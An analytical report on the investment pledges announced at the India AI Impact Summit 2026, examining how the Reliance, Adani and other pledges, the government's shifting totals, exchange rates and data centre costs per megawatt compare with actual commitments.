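# Investment pledges at the India AI Impact Summit 2026

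## The summit, the units and the stages of a data centre investment

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (the IT ministry) held in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris, and the first held in the Global South. Heads of state, the chiefs of the large AI companies and members of the public attended. The ministry counted about 600,000 visitors, according to Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

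Governments adopted a non-binding declaration, and companies promised money. Nolan (2026) wrote in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, a report for Fortune, that the week was "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Nolan was referring to the diplomacy, but the same question applies to the investment. A pledge is a public statement that a company will invest a sum, whether or not it is bound to do so.

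The pledges came to more than $200 billion. Mandayam, a Reuters reporter, listed the major deals on 19 February. In a closing statement on 2 March, the IT ministry also named two American venture capital firms, General Catalyst and Lightspeed (Rediff, *AI Summit*, 2026).

| Company | Sum | Period | Date announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries and Jio, its telecoms arm | Rs 10 lakh crore (about $110 billion) | Seven years, from 2026 | 19 February |
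| Adani Group | $100 billion | By 2035 | 17 February |
| Microsoft | $50 billion across the Global South | By 2030 | 18 February |
| Google | $15 billion, for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam | 2026 to 2030 | October 2025; restated in summit week |
| Lightspeed Venture Partners | $10 billion | None given | Summit week |
| General Catalyst | $5 billion | Five years | Summit week |
| Yotta Data Services | More than $2 billion | None given | 18 February |
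| Blackstone and co-investors, in the AI cloud start-up Neysa | $600 million | None given | Summit week |
| Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), with OpenAI as customer | No sum | None given | 19 February |
| TCS with the chip maker AMD | No sum; up to 200 megawatts | None given | Summit week |
| Larsen & Toubro with the chip maker Nvidia | No sum; a proposed venture | None given | Summit week |

Reliance, an oil, retail and telecoms conglomerate, and Adani, which runs ports, airports and power plants, account for most of the money. Microsoft's $50 billion is for many countries, and builds on the $17.5 billion it promised India the year before. General Catalyst and Lightspeed buy shares in young companies and do not usually build data centres. The heading in Mandayam's list wrongly has Adani investing through 2030. The text beneath it and the company's own release, Adani Enterprises' *Adani Commits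 USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), both give 2035.

### Lakh, crore and the dollar

A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million, so a lakh crore is one trillion and Rs 10 lakh crore is 10 trillion rupees. Indians use both units for people as well as money, so the Digital India page gives the 600,000 visitors as "6 lakh". Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, used trillions in his summit speech, promising "Rs 10 trillion over the next seven years" (*Mukesh Ambani, Chairman and Managing Director, Reliance Industries Limited*, edited text).

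The pledge's value in dollars depends on the day's exchange rate. Mandayam valued the 10 trillion rupees at $109.8 billion, which implies a rate of about 91.1 rupees to the dollar. Most reports rounded the dollar figure to $110 billion. The rupee then weakened and partly recovered. The later rates in the table below come from Business Today's *The rupee is back near 92 after hitting 96.9 in May* (2026), The Pioneer's *Rupee closes at 94.59 against US dollar* (2026) and Nagaland Post's *Rupee falls 2 paise to close at 92.97 against US dollar* (2026).

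| Date in 2026 | Rupees per dollar | Rs 10 lakh crore in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | 91.1 | $109.8 billion |
| May | 96.9 | $103.2 billion |
| 3 September | 94.59 | $105.7 billion |
| 3 December | 92.97 | $107.6 billion |

Between February and May, the dollar value of Reliance's pledge fell by $6.6 billion, more than General Catalyst's entire pledge, solely because of the change in the exchange rate.

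The exchange rate matters because chip makers price AI chips in dollars, so a fixed sum in rupees buys fewer of them when the rupee falls. A $3 million rack of servers costs Rs 27.3 crore at the February rate and Rs 29.1 crore at the May rate. Adani made its pledge in dollars, so the amount it needs in rupees rises instead. Its $100 billion was about Rs 9.1 lakh crore in February and Rs 9.7 lakh crore in May, and a group that earns largely in rupees would have to raise the extra money.

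### What the money buys

Spending on a data centre is mostly capital expenditure (capex), meaning money for long-lived assets such as buildings, power plants and servers. The land and the building's shell usually cost the least. The electrical and cooling equipment costs more, and includes a substation, transformers, batteries, backup generators, and chillers or pipes that carry liquid to the chips. In an AI data centre, the largest expense is usually the servers, with their graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), memory and networking. The spending may also cover off-site solar and wind farms to power the data centre, and fibre or undersea cables to connect it to users.

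Companies choose which of these items to include in their figures. Adani Enterprises allocated the $100 billion to "AI-ready" data centres, listed $55 billion for renewable energy separately, and expected a further $150 billion of investment across server manufacturing, cloud platforms and supporting industries. An "AI-ready" building has enough power and cooling for AI servers, but the term does not specify who pays for the servers. Yotta, an Indian data centre company, said its project of more than $2 billion would use Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, so its figure most likely includes their cost.

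Engineers measure a data centre's size in megawatts (MW) of electrical power, or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW), because power usually limits how much computing a site can hold. Floor area is a poor guide because racks differ widely in how much power they draw. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts, many times what a rack of ordinary business servers needs, so a megawatt can run only seven or eight Blackwell racks. Landlords also tend to charge rent by the kilowatt.

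Some companies count only the power that reaches a data centre's computers in its megawatts, while others count everything the site draws. In a hot climate, cooling can add a third or more. Generating capacity is a plant's rated output, and solar panels in India produce about a quarter of theirs, averaged over day and night. Ambani offered "up to 10 GW of ready green power surplus". If all of that were solar, it could run perhaps 2.5 GW of computers round the clock, provided there was a great deal of storage.

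How much capacity a pledge will buy depends most on whether it includes chips. Suppose, in round numbers, that a building with its power and cooling costs $10 million per megawatt, and the AI servers to fill it cost another $30 million. One gigawatt then costs $10 billion without servers and $40 billion with them, so a pledge of $100 billion would pay for 10 GW of empty buildings or 2.5 GW of working AI computers. Real prices vary by country and year, but the gap is wide enough that comparing two companies' dollars per megawatt is meaningless unless both figures include chips or both exclude them.

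Chips also age faster than buildings, so owners commonly write off servers over about five or six years and buildings over decades. A programme that runs to 2035 and covers chips may therefore include the cost of replacing some of them, which raises the dollar total without adding megawatts.

Often a landlord builds the data centre and rents space in it to a hyperscaler, a company such as Google or Microsoft that runs very large data centres for cloud and AI services. The hyperscaler brings its own servers, so both companies can announce an investment in the same site. If the hyperscaler counts its future rent as investment, the total includes the cost of the building twice.

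### From announcement to operation

A data centre plan goes through seven stages of commitment: announcement, memorandum, board approval, financing, customer contract, construction and operation. Withdrawing generally gets more expensive as the plan advances. The order can vary, since a developer may sign a customer before it has raised a loan, and parts of one pledge can be at different stages. Ambani told the summit that construction had begun at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, and that more than 120 MW would come online in the second half of 2026. That is a small part of a plan for several gigawatts. Assessing any pledge therefore requires knowing how much capacity or money has reached each stage.

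A company that abandons an announced investment faces some embarrassment and perhaps less credibility with investors the next time it announces a large one. A speech or press release is enough to show that a project has reached this stage. A stock exchange filing can look like a firmer commitment than it is. Adani Enterprises sent its release to India's two main exchanges under the subject "Submission of Media Release", with a covering letter that mentions no board decision. Indian law penalises companies that mislead the market, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a plan dropped years later for commercial reasons was misleading from the start.

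A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed statement of intent, often between a company and a state government, and it usually creates no duty to invest. A company that withdraws loses goodwill and whatever the state had offered in return, such as cheap land or relief from electricity duty. The text of the memorandum shows whether any clause is binding. A press notice listing signatories and sums shows only that a signing took place. Larsen & Toubro's deal with Nvidia, listed by Mandayam as a "proposed venture", belongs at this level or below it.

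Board approval is more serious, because directors have to review the budget for a particular project before they release the money. They can still reverse the decision, but the company may lose its deposits and the money spent on design, and the directors will have to explain the change to shareholders. A stock exchange filing on the board's decision is the proof of approval. When a listed company reports a material addition to its capacity, SEBI, India's securities regulator, requires it to give the size of the addition, the period, the investment and the means of financing, none of which has to be included in a summit speech.

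It also matters which company's board approves the investment. Adani's pledge came from the Adani Group, a family of companies with no single board to approve it. Asianet Newsable's *India AI Summit 2026* (2026) reported that the IT ministry attributed the pledge to Adani Enterprises, one listed company in the group. The group's data centre business is run by AdaniConneX, a joint venture of Adani Enterprises and the US company EdgeConneX. The venture is not listed on a stock exchange, so outsiders learn about its decisions mainly through its parent companies and lenders.

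Financing means that lenders or shareholders have signed agreements to provide the money. A borrower that cancels loses its arrangement fees, must repay what it has borrowed, and may owe a charge on the unused part of the loan. Indian companies that borrow against their assets must register the lender's claim with the Registrar of Companies, where the public can inspect it. Reports by credit rating agencies are often more useful, since many give a project's cost, its split between debt and equity, and its progress. By this measure, Blackstone's deal looks firmer than most of the larger pledges because Nolan reported an equity investment of a stated size in a named company.

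A customer contract is typically a lease of many years for a fixed number of megawatts, which gives the landlord an income to borrow against. A landlord that then pulls out may owe damages, and it offends one of the few customers that rent on this scale. The best evidence of a contract is a disclosure by both parties that includes the megawatts and the length of the lease. TCS and OpenAI both announced that OpenAI would be the first customer of TCS's data centre unit, which is stronger evidence than an announcement by only one of them. A company's order book, which is the capacity customers have contracted for, whether or not it is built, is weaker evidence when the customers are not named. Talks are not evidence of a contract. Adani Enterprises named Google and Microsoft as partners and then mentioned "discussion with other major players", and only the named partnerships could include contracts.

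Once construction starts, the money goes into things that are hard to sell. A half-finished hall with no power connection is worth far less than it cost. Servers are easier to resell, but they lose value every month they sit idle, so a company has good reason to order them late. Contract awards to builders and dated satellite pictures can show that work has begun, and capital work in progress in the annual accounts shows roughly how much a company has spent on unfinished assets. An environmental clearance shows only that the company may build, and a foundation-stone ceremony is even weaker evidence of progress.

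In the operation stage, the site has power and its computers are running for users. A company that withdraws now has to sell or write off a working asset and give up its income. The proof of this stage is a filing that commercial operations have begun, or a quarterly report that lists the megawatts now live separately from those planned, ordered or under construction. Without that separation, a large number can mislead. For example, Adani Enterprises described an "existing 2 GW national data centre", a phrase that doesn't show how many of the 2,000 megawatts were live.

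## What the government counted

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, announced most of the official totals, which rose, fell and rose again between January and March 2026. At different times, officials described the money as expected, as announced by companies, or as "committed" by investors, which most readers take to mean that someone is bound to pay.

| Date in 2026 | Total | Wording | What it covered | Period |
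|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $70 billion, with $50–80 billion more to come | Already secured; the rest likely | AI infrastructure | 12 months for the additional money |
| 17 February, press briefing | More than $200 billion | "an expectation" | AI, including infrastructure | Two years |
| 17 February, student event | Up to $200 billion, plus about $17 billion of venture capital | "we have got commitments" | Infrastructure, with venture capital separate | None given |
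| 20 February | Over $250 billion, plus about $20 billion of venture capital | "pledges", "committed by investors" | Infrastructure, with venture capital separate | None given |
| 2 March | Over $200 billion | "expected" | Infrastructure, AI models, hardware and applications | None given |
| March, reply in Parliament | Over $250 billion | Commitments that companies "announced" | Infrastructure, AI models, hardware and applications | None given |

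### How the total changed

The January figure covers what companies had promised before the summit opened. Vaishnaw gave it in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos, as Chakravorty reported in *India to See Up To $150 Bn AI Infrastructure Investments in 2026*. Chakravorty also listed the past year's big announcements: $15 billion from Google, more than $20 billion from Microsoft and $35 billion from Amazon. Those add up to $70 billion, so they are very likely what the minister had in mind. Amazon plans to spend its half on expanding its business in India, with a focus on AI, according to Roy (2026) in *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment*, so some of that money may have little to do with AI data centres.

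On 17 February, the second day of the summit, Vaishnaw said "There is an expectation of more than 200 billion dollars in investment" over two years, according to Lokmat Times in *Over $200 billion AI investment expected in 2 years, asserts Minister Vaishnaw* (2026). The Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity office, was similarly careful in *India's AI Moment* (2026), writing that the money was "likely to flow". But Business Today (2026) reported that Vaishnaw, also on 17 February, told a student contest that "we have got commitments" for up to $200 billion of infrastructure funding, then called this "the level of interest the world has". He therefore described roughly the same $200 billion as a forecast, a commitment and an interest, which mean very different things to a lender or a builder.

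News reports also differed on what the money was for. ThePrint, in *India to attract investments worth $200 billion in data centres* (2026), assigned the whole sum to data centres. Outlook Business, in *$200 Bn Investment Planned Across Five AI Layers*, spread it across areas ranging from infrastructure and shared computing to applications.

The only official split of the $200 billion came from Vaishnaw that day. *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments* (Kariappa, 2026) reports that he counted about $70 billion as committed and about $90 billion as announced, and expected further deals to push the total past $200 billion. *AI Powerhouse* (2026) gives the same split. Kariappa warned that the $200 billion was "not a single cheque being signed today". The $70 billion matches the January figure, so the summit had added nothing to the committed total. The $90 billion is harder to identify.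 It can't include all of Adani's pledge, which the group made that same day, because that pledge is larger. By the minister's own count, at least $40 billion of the $200 billion, a fifth, had not yet been announced by any company.

Three days later Vaishnaw told a press conference that infrastructure investment had "already crossed 250 billion dollars". He had just asked two officials for the number, which was "growing each day", and he named no companies when he gave it, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Deccan Chronicle, in *$250 Billion Infra Commitments Secured at AI Summit*, reported that the sum covered power systems and digital connectivity as well as data centres and computing. Asianet Newsable, in *India gets $250B infra, $20B VC pledges at AI Summit* (2026), added the venture capital for a total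 of more than $270 billion. Reuters, in *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India* (2026), reported the minister's $250 billion but itself put the pledges at "more than $200 billion".

Reliance announced its $110 billion between the minister's two statements. If India already had $200 billion of commitments on 17 February, Reliance's pledge alone would have raised the total to $310 billion, but Vaishnaw's figure rose by only about $50 billion. The two figures are therefore unlikely to be totals from the same growing list. Either the first allowed for pledges that companies had not yet made, or the second left out some of what the first had included.

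Later in the briefing, a journalist asked how the summit's non-binding declaration and the AI companies' voluntary promises on responsible AI would be put into practice. Vaishnaw spoke of "real action, real MOUs" in reply. Because the question was not about the investments, his answer does not show that the $250 billion was backed by memorandums of understanding.

The ministry gave a lower figure in its written statement of 2 March, when it "expected" over $200 billion (The Morung Express, *Over $200 billion to be infused in creating AI-related infra in India*, 2026). Later that month, Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, returned to the higher figure. He told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that companies and others had "announced investment commitments exceeding USD 250 billion", according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*. Prasada applied that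 figure to the whole industry, including AI models and applications, whereas Vaishnaw had used $250 billion for infrastructure alone, with venture capital counted separately.

Prasada also told MPs that large Indian companies had announced plans for "over USD 100 billion". That is true, but Reliance and Adani had promised $210 billion between them. Taken at face value, the reply suggests that up to $150 billion had come from foreign investors and smaller Indian firms, but the ministry's statement of 2 March lists far less from them.

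### Where the $240 billion comes from

Many readers will have seen a different number, $240 billion. Rediff attributed it to the statement of 2 March, although The Morung Express, reporting on the same statement, gave only "over $200 billion". The ministry has not published a breakdown, but the sums it listed for individual companies produce the figure exactly:

| Company | Sum in the statement |
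|---|---|
| Reliance | $110 billion |
| Adani | $100 billion |
| Google | $15 billion |
| Lightspeed | $10 billion |
| General Catalyst | $5 billion |
| Tata, with OpenAI | None |
| Total | $240 billion |

This is a reconstruction, but the exact match makes another explanation unlikely. Rediff's headline lists Tata among the investors, but Tata adds nothing to the total because it announced a partnership without giving an amount. Microsoft, Yotta and Neysa are not on the list.

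Reliance and Adani account for 87.5 percent of the $240 billion. If either company spends only half of what it promised, the shortfall will be larger than the combined pledges of Google, Lightspeed and General Catalyst.

The ministry used different words for different companies. Reliance "pledged", Adani "announced plans to invest", and General Catalyst announced an "investment commitment". Rediff combined all of these into a single "commitment" in its opening sentence. The ministry's statement does not show that any of the five had gone beyond an announcement, the first stage of commitment, although some of the projects may have.

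### The venture capital

General Catalyst's $5 billion is the easier of the two venture capital pledges to check, because the firm described it in some detail. In *All In On India* (2026), it promised the money over five years to companies from their first funding round through later growth. The ministry counted all of it as AI investment, but AI is one of five fields the firm named, and a good part will probably go to the others, which are healthcare, defence technology, financial technology and consumer technology. The firm's existing Indian investments include the grocery delivery company Zepto and the manufacturer Jeh Aerospace. The pledge is a large increase on the $500 million to $1 billion the firm had previously set aside for India, according to Vishwakarma, in *General Catalyst to invest $5 billion in India's startup ecosystem*.

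Lightspeed's $10 billion is more doubtful. In December 2025 Lightspeed announced that it had raised over $9 billion in six new funds to back companies "worldwide". The law firm Davis Polk's *Lightspeed $9 billion fundraise across six new funds* lists five funds of between $600 million and $3.3 billion, and another $1.25 billion in vehicles with one investor each. Together they come to about $9.1 billion, and none of the named funds is for India. To invest $10 billion in India alone, Lightspeed would need more than it had just raised for the whole world.

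The firm's managing director, Bejul Somaia, spoke at the summit on 19 February. He discussed healthcare, education and the falling cost of AI, and urged Indian founders to build applications, but did not mention a sum (Digital Watch transcript, *Keynote-Bejul Somaia*, 2026). Asia Tech Review's *India bets big on AI* also connected Lightspeed's Indian plans with the $9 billion raised in December. The most likely explanation is that someone rounded this worldwide total up to $10 billion and entered it as an Indian pledge. Lightspeed will certainly invest some of the money in India, but the $10 billion shouldn't count as Indian investment until the firm says it is.

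Vaishnaw put the venture capital total at about $17 billion on 17 February and about $20 billion three days later, but the two firms in the March statement account for only $15 billion. Other funds may make up some of the difference. Asia Tech Review reported that Peak XV, formerly the Indian and Southeast Asian arm of the American firm Sequoia, closed a $1.3 billion fund around the time of the summit.

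### Old money and double counting

Google announced its $15 billion in October 2025, four months before the summit, so it counts as planned investment in India but not as a result of the summit. Without the Google and Lightspeed money, the total falls from $240 billion to $215 billion, of which $210 billion is from Reliance and Adani.

Google's hub may also be counted twice in the total. Google is building it with AdaniConneX, so Adani's $100 billion could include the cost of the buildings and Google's $15 billion could include rent for them. Neither company has said how the two pledges fit together, but any overlap would be at most $15 billion, about 6 percent of the $240 billion.

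A similar problem could affect the $250 billion, but its maximum size can't be calculated. Infrastructure pledges from Reliance, Adani and Google total $225 billion, so if Vaishnaw counted all three in full, more than $25 billion must have come from others. Microsoft's earlier $17.5 billion for India is an obvious candidate. Adani also named Microsoft as a partner, so some of Microsoft's money might pay for buildings that Adani has already counted.

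Double counting is a real fault in the total but a fairly small one. The number of years involved makes far more difference.

### Two years or ten

The official forecast of 17 February was for more than $200 billion in two years. The companies that make up most of the total gave themselves much longer. If each spends the same amount every year, two years of spending looks like this:

| Company | Pledge | Years | Per year | In two years |
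|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | $110 billion | 7 | $15.7 billion | $31.4 billion |
| Adani | $100 billion | 10 | $10.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Google | $15 billion | 5 | $3.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Total | $225 billion | | $28.7 billion | $57.4 billion |

To reach $200 billion, the three would have to spend about three and a half times as fast as this.

Other pledges close only part of the gap. Roy described Microsoft's $17.5 billion as a four-year plan, which adds nearly $9 billion over two years. Amazon's $35 billion by 2030 adds about $14 billion, if it is spread over five years and all of it counts toward the forecast. General Catalyst's pledge adds $2 billion. Even if Lightspeed spent its entire $10 billion in India within two years, the total would be about $92 billion, less than half of the forecast.

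Spending on a new site usually starts slowly because the servers come last. Assuming an even pace therefore probably overstates spending in the first two years for a company starting from bare ground. A company that already has sites under construction could spend faster.

In January Vaishnaw had counted commitments, and in February he may have meant that companies would announce $200 billion within two years, whenever they spent it. On this more generous reading, the forecast came true in two days, because the $70 billion from before the summit, Adani's $100 billion and Reliance's $110 billion totalled $280 billion by 19 February. But announcements alone would fulfil such a forecast, and this reading is hard to reconcile with the Press Information Bureau's phrase about money that would "flow" into India over the next two years.

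The same mixing of periods distorts comparisons with the United States. Jett and Perlo (2026), in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, set the $210 billion from Reliance and Adani beside the more than $630 billion that American technology giants expected to spend in 2026. The American figure covers one year, while the Indian pledges cover seven years for one group and about ten for the other. The pledges total about a third of the American figure, but spread evenly they would come to $25.7 billion a year, or about 4 percent of it.

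The $630 billion was a February forecast of the companies' worldwide spending, including in India. It is still firmer than a pledge, because investors can see within months whether the companies are on course to meet it. Large American technology companies tell shareholders how much they expect to spend in the coming year, then report their actual spending each quarter.

### The government's case for its count

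Vaishnaw told the press conference that the numbers were important, but that it mattered more that "the world has confidence on India's role in the new AI age". Governments often publish such totals to attract further investors. A company deciding where to build may reasonably care that its rivals have announced plans in a country, even if some of those plans later shrink. Roy reported that India had also offered something more concrete, a long tax holiday for data centres.

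The written statement also deserves some credit for its caution. The ministry called the money "expected" and chose "over $200 billion" when its own list would have supported $240 billion. It stated how long the money from Reliance, Adani and General Catalyst would take to arrive. It did not estimate a sum for Tata, and it left out Microsoft's $50 billion for the Global South. Prasada also told MPs that the government had not designed the summit to estimate growth or jobs.

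However, the list is weak evidence for the claim about the world's confidence. Only $30 billion of the $240 billion comes from foreign companies, and only General Catalyst's $5 billion remains after excluding Google's older pledge and Lightspeed's worldwide funds. The other $210 billion is from Indian conglomerates promising to invest in their own country, which is good for India if it happens but doesn't show what foreigners think. The $70 billion from Google, Microsoft and Amazon is much better evidence for Vaishnaw's point, and all of it was in place before the summit.

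### Who tracks the pledges

No ministry appears to publish a register of the pledges or report on their progress. The IT ministry's Digital India site has a page about the summit with "Major AI Investment Commitments" in its title. The page's single paragraph covers attendance and the number of delegations but names no investor or sum. The update date on the site was 23 October 2026, eight months after the summit.

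Prasada's March reply to questions from three MPs about the summit did not give Parliament a list either. He said the government had spent Rs 65 crore (about $7 million) on the summit up to 9 March, but he gave only the rounded totals for the pledges.

The ministry can give much more exact figures for its own money. Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology asked it for a roadmap of investment in AI, and the ministry answered with the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for computing, AI models and training. The committee published the answer in March in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The mission has Rs 10,371.92 crore (about $1.1 billion) for five years, which the ministry divided into eight items. The largest is Rs 4,563.36 crore for computing, and the smallest is Rs 20.46 crore for safe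 and trusted AI. The answer covers only public money. The last hearing was in late January, before the summit, so the ministry could not have told the committee about the pledges made there, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon had already announced their $70 billion.

A register of the private pledges would need little more detail than that budget table. It would list each company's projects, their size in megawatts, the stage each had reached and the money spent so far. Without such a register, the companies are the main source for what they promised.

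## What Reliance and Adani said they would do

Reliance made its pledge in one sentence of a speech, and Adani made its pledge in a three-page media release. The two pledges account for $210 billion of the summit's total, and neither text includes a budget.

### Ambani's speech

Mukesh Ambani spoke on 19 February, and FinTech BizNews' *AI Is Akshaya Patra, RIL To Invest Rs10 Tn* (2026) printed the full text of his speech. He said Jio would cut the cost of AI as sharply as it had cut the cost of mobile data. He also announced that "Jio, together with Reliance, will invest Rs10 lakh crores" over seven years, starting in 2026, and that a business called Jio Intelligence would build computing infrastructure in India.

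Ambani called the money "patient, disciplined, nation-building capital" but did not say that it would pay for the infrastructure, or name anything else it would buy. Journalists made that connection. Free Press Journal's *Reliance Industries Ltd Pivots To AI With $110 Billion Investment Plan* (2026) described an investment in artificial intelligence, and Entrepreneur India's *India Cannot Afford to Rent Intelligence* (2026) described the two companies as building "artificial intelligence and data infrastructure". Ambani surely wanted an audience at an AI summit to understand him that way, but his loose wording would let Reliance count spending it might have made anyway, such as upgrades to Jio's phone network.

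He didn't divide the sum between Jio and Reliance either. The division became more important on 19 June, when the board of Jio Platforms, which runs Jio, approved a draft prospectus for a stock market listing. Mukesh Ambani announced this at Reliance Industries' annual general meeting (*Transcript- RIL AGM- 19 June 2026*, 2026). Potential investors in Jio would want to know how much of the Rs 10 lakh crore it has to provide. The builder's name had also changed by then. Ambani's son Akash, who runs Jio Platforms, told the meeting that Reliance Intelligence, an AI business the group had announced in 2025, was building the Jamnagar site. Jio Intelligence may be another name for the same business, but the two names suggest different owners.

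The infrastructure plan has three parts: data centres, power, and computing spread through Jio's network. Ambani was most specific about the data centres. He said the first phase at Jamnagar, about 120 MW, was due in the second half of 2026, and he saw "a clear path to gigawatt-scale compute" after that. He gave no final capacity and no date after 2026. In June Akash Ambani promised the first 120 MW "by the end of 2026", the latest date that fits the February timeline.

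The 10 GW of surplus green power that Ambani called "ready" was to come mainly from solar farms in Kutch, an arid district of Gujarat, and in Andhra Pradesh. Reliance almost certainly did not have 10 GW of its own solar power to spare in February. Four months later, Ambani's other son, Anant, who leads the energy businesses, told shareholders that Reliance was still developing the Kutch site and that the transmission line from there to Jamnagar was under construction. He also said the group's new factory had so far made nearly 1 GW of its advanced solar modules.

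Anant Ambani expected the finished Kutch site to generate more than 40 billion units (kilowatt-hours) of electricity a year, an average of about 4.6 GW. That could supply roughly 3.5 GW of computers and their cooling. But whether any of it is surplus depends on the group's other plans. Reliance also wants to make green chemicals equivalent to 3 million tonnes of hydrogen a year within ten years. Splitting water takes around 50 units of electricity per kilogram of hydrogen, so that target alone would need about 150 billion units a year, nearly four times Kutch's expected output.

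The third part is edge computing, which puts smaller servers close to users so that answers come back faster. Ambani wanted it to reach shops, clinics, classrooms and farms. He did not give the number of sites, the capacity in megawatts or the cost. This will be the hardest part for outsiders to track, because edge servers can share buildings, fibre and power supplies with the phone network.

### What Ambani left out

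Ambani gave no yearly schedule, but Rs 10 lakh crore spread evenly over seven years is about Rs 1.43 lakh crore a year. Reliance spent almost the same amount on capital expenditure across all its businesses in the financial year that ended in March 2026, Rs 1.44 lakh crore. According to Reliance Industries' *Financial Performance and Review*, most of that went to growth projects in oil-to-chemicals and New Energy, the division that makes solar panels and batteries.

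Ambani did not say whether the pledge is all new money or includes solar farms, batteries and network equipment that Reliance had already planned. If it is all new, Reliance has to roughly double its investment and keep it at that level until the early 2030s. The increase could be much smaller if the pledge includes those earlier plans. Ambani also did not mention loans, share sales, partners' money or profits as sources of funds.

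Reliance has described the plan several times since, with differences that bear on this question.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Ambani's summit speech | Rs 10 lakh crore over seven years | None stated; data centres, green power and edge computing follow in the next announcement |
| 27 May | Ambani's letter to shareholders | None | "Sovereign AI capabilities" |
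| Reported 30 May | Company post on X about the annual report | Rs 10 lakh crore, no period | "Multi-gigawatt-scale AI-ready data centres" |
| 19 June | Annual general meeting | None | Data centres at Jamnagar, with Kutch as a New Energy project |

The post on X, quoted in The Tribune's *RIL to invest in sovereign AI infrastructure*, is the narrowest version. Read literally, it assigns the full sum to data centres and leaves nothing for solar farms or edge computing. The Tribune also says that Ambani made the remarks in the annual report, but his letter there, Reliance Industries' *Chairman and Managing Director’s Statement*, gives no figure for AI. The post is weak evidence that Reliance has narrowed the plan, because whoever wrote it may have been shortening the speech.

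At Reliance's annual meeting, the speakers gave shareholders a sum and a period for some other plans, such as Rs 30,000 crore over three years for food factories. They did not repeat the Rs 10 lakh crore figure, which is more than 30 times as large. Mukesh Ambani told the meeting that the AI infrastructure would "fully operationalise over the next couple of years". He may have meant the first phase at Jamnagar, because the pledge covers seven years of spending.

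Reliance's Rs 10 lakh crore very likely includes servers, since the company is evidently installing chips itself and not just renting out space. At the meeting, Akash Ambani said Reliance was bringing into service an "initial fleet" of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with the computing power of more than 75,000 of Nvidia's older H100s when running trained AI models. The full 120 MW could hold the equivalent of more than 200,000 H100s, so the initial fleet would use about 45 MW. He did not say how many GB300s the fleet had or what they cost.

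### Adani's release

The Adani Group's pledge is more specific than Reliance's, for which Ambani specified only the first seven years and the first 120 MW. In Adani Enterprises' release to the stock exchanges on 17 February, the group announced "a direct investment of USD 100 billion" by 2035 in data centres that run on renewable energy. AdaniConneX would expand from 2 GW "toward a 5 GW target".

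The group gave no interim targets, so it could spend very little before 2030 and still be on schedule. The word "toward" also weakens its capacity target. The release names several cities and partners but gives no breakdown by site.

The $55 billion for renewable power, including a very large battery system, is in addition to the $100 billion, and a newswire version of the Adani Group's release describes it as "separately committed". But the group also described the 5 GW platform as combining power generation, transmission and computing, so some of the electrical equipment could be counted in either sum. The release gives no deadline for the $55 billion and doesn't make clear whether the group had already planned this spending before the summit.

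### Why $250 billion is not Adani's pledge

The often-quoted $250 billion is the $100 billion Adani pledged plus the $150 billion it expects that investment to "catalyse" in related industries by 2035. The group calls the result a "USD 250 billion AI infrastructure ecosystem".

The extra $150 billion is Adani's forecast of spending around its data centres, mostly by other companies, and not a promise to spend the money itself. In the release, the group does not name those companies or explain how it arrived at the number. In another newswire version, the Adani Group (2026) wrote that its own investment "could catalyse" the $150 billion and called the $250 billion "projected".

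The division between the two sums is unclear. Adani said it would "co-invest" in factories for transformers, power electronics and cooling equipment. Those industries are included in the $150 billion, so a small part of that money might come from Adani.

Vaishnaw's total for the entire summit was also $250 billion, the same as Adani's figure, and Entrepreneur India used the number to mean the summit total. The two figures are unrelated. If the minister had counted Adani at $250 billion, Adani alone would have reached his total, with nothing left for Reliance or Google.

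### The cost per megawatt

Adani's $100 billion implies a price of $20 million per megawatt if spread over the full 5 GW, or about $33 million if spread over the 3 GW it plans to add. The table also shows the results for the other sums in the release.

| Money counted | Per MW over 5 GW | Per MW over the 3 GW added |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, Adani's direct investment | $20 million | $33 million |
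| $155 billion, with the renewable energy | $31 million | $52 million |
| $250 billion, the whole "ecosystem" | $50 million | $83 million |

Which column is correct depends on how much of the "existing" 2 GW Adani had already built and paid for. If most of it was still only planned in February, the $100 billion has to pay for that capacity too, and the figures for 5 GW are more accurate.

An ordinary data centre in India cost roughly $6 million to $8 million per megawatt in 2024 and 2025, without servers, according to industry estimates. A building with liquid cooling for AI costs more, perhaps $10 million per megawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a fully equipped AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, or $50 million to $60 million per megawatt. Nvidia sells the chips, which are the most expensive part, so Huang has a reason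 to talk about large budgets, but other estimates that include the newest chips are also $40 million or more per megawatt.

Adani's lower figure, $20 million, is two to three times the cost of an ordinary Indian building, but the higher figure, $33 million, is still too little to fill every hall with new AI chips. So the $100 billion seems to cover more than buildings but less than complete AI data centres.

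Adani may buy servers for some of the space. If the buildings cost $10 million per megawatt and the servers $30 million to $40 million, adding 3 GW of buildings would take $30 billion, and the remaining $70 billion would buy servers for about 1.8 to 2.3 GW. If Adani has to pay for all 5 GW of buildings, it would have $50 billion left, enough to equip 1.3 to 1.7 GW. The release gives this reading some support, because Adani promised to reserve "a significant portion of GPU capacity" for Indian start-ups and researchers, and it would be unlikely to promise that if someone else owned the chips.

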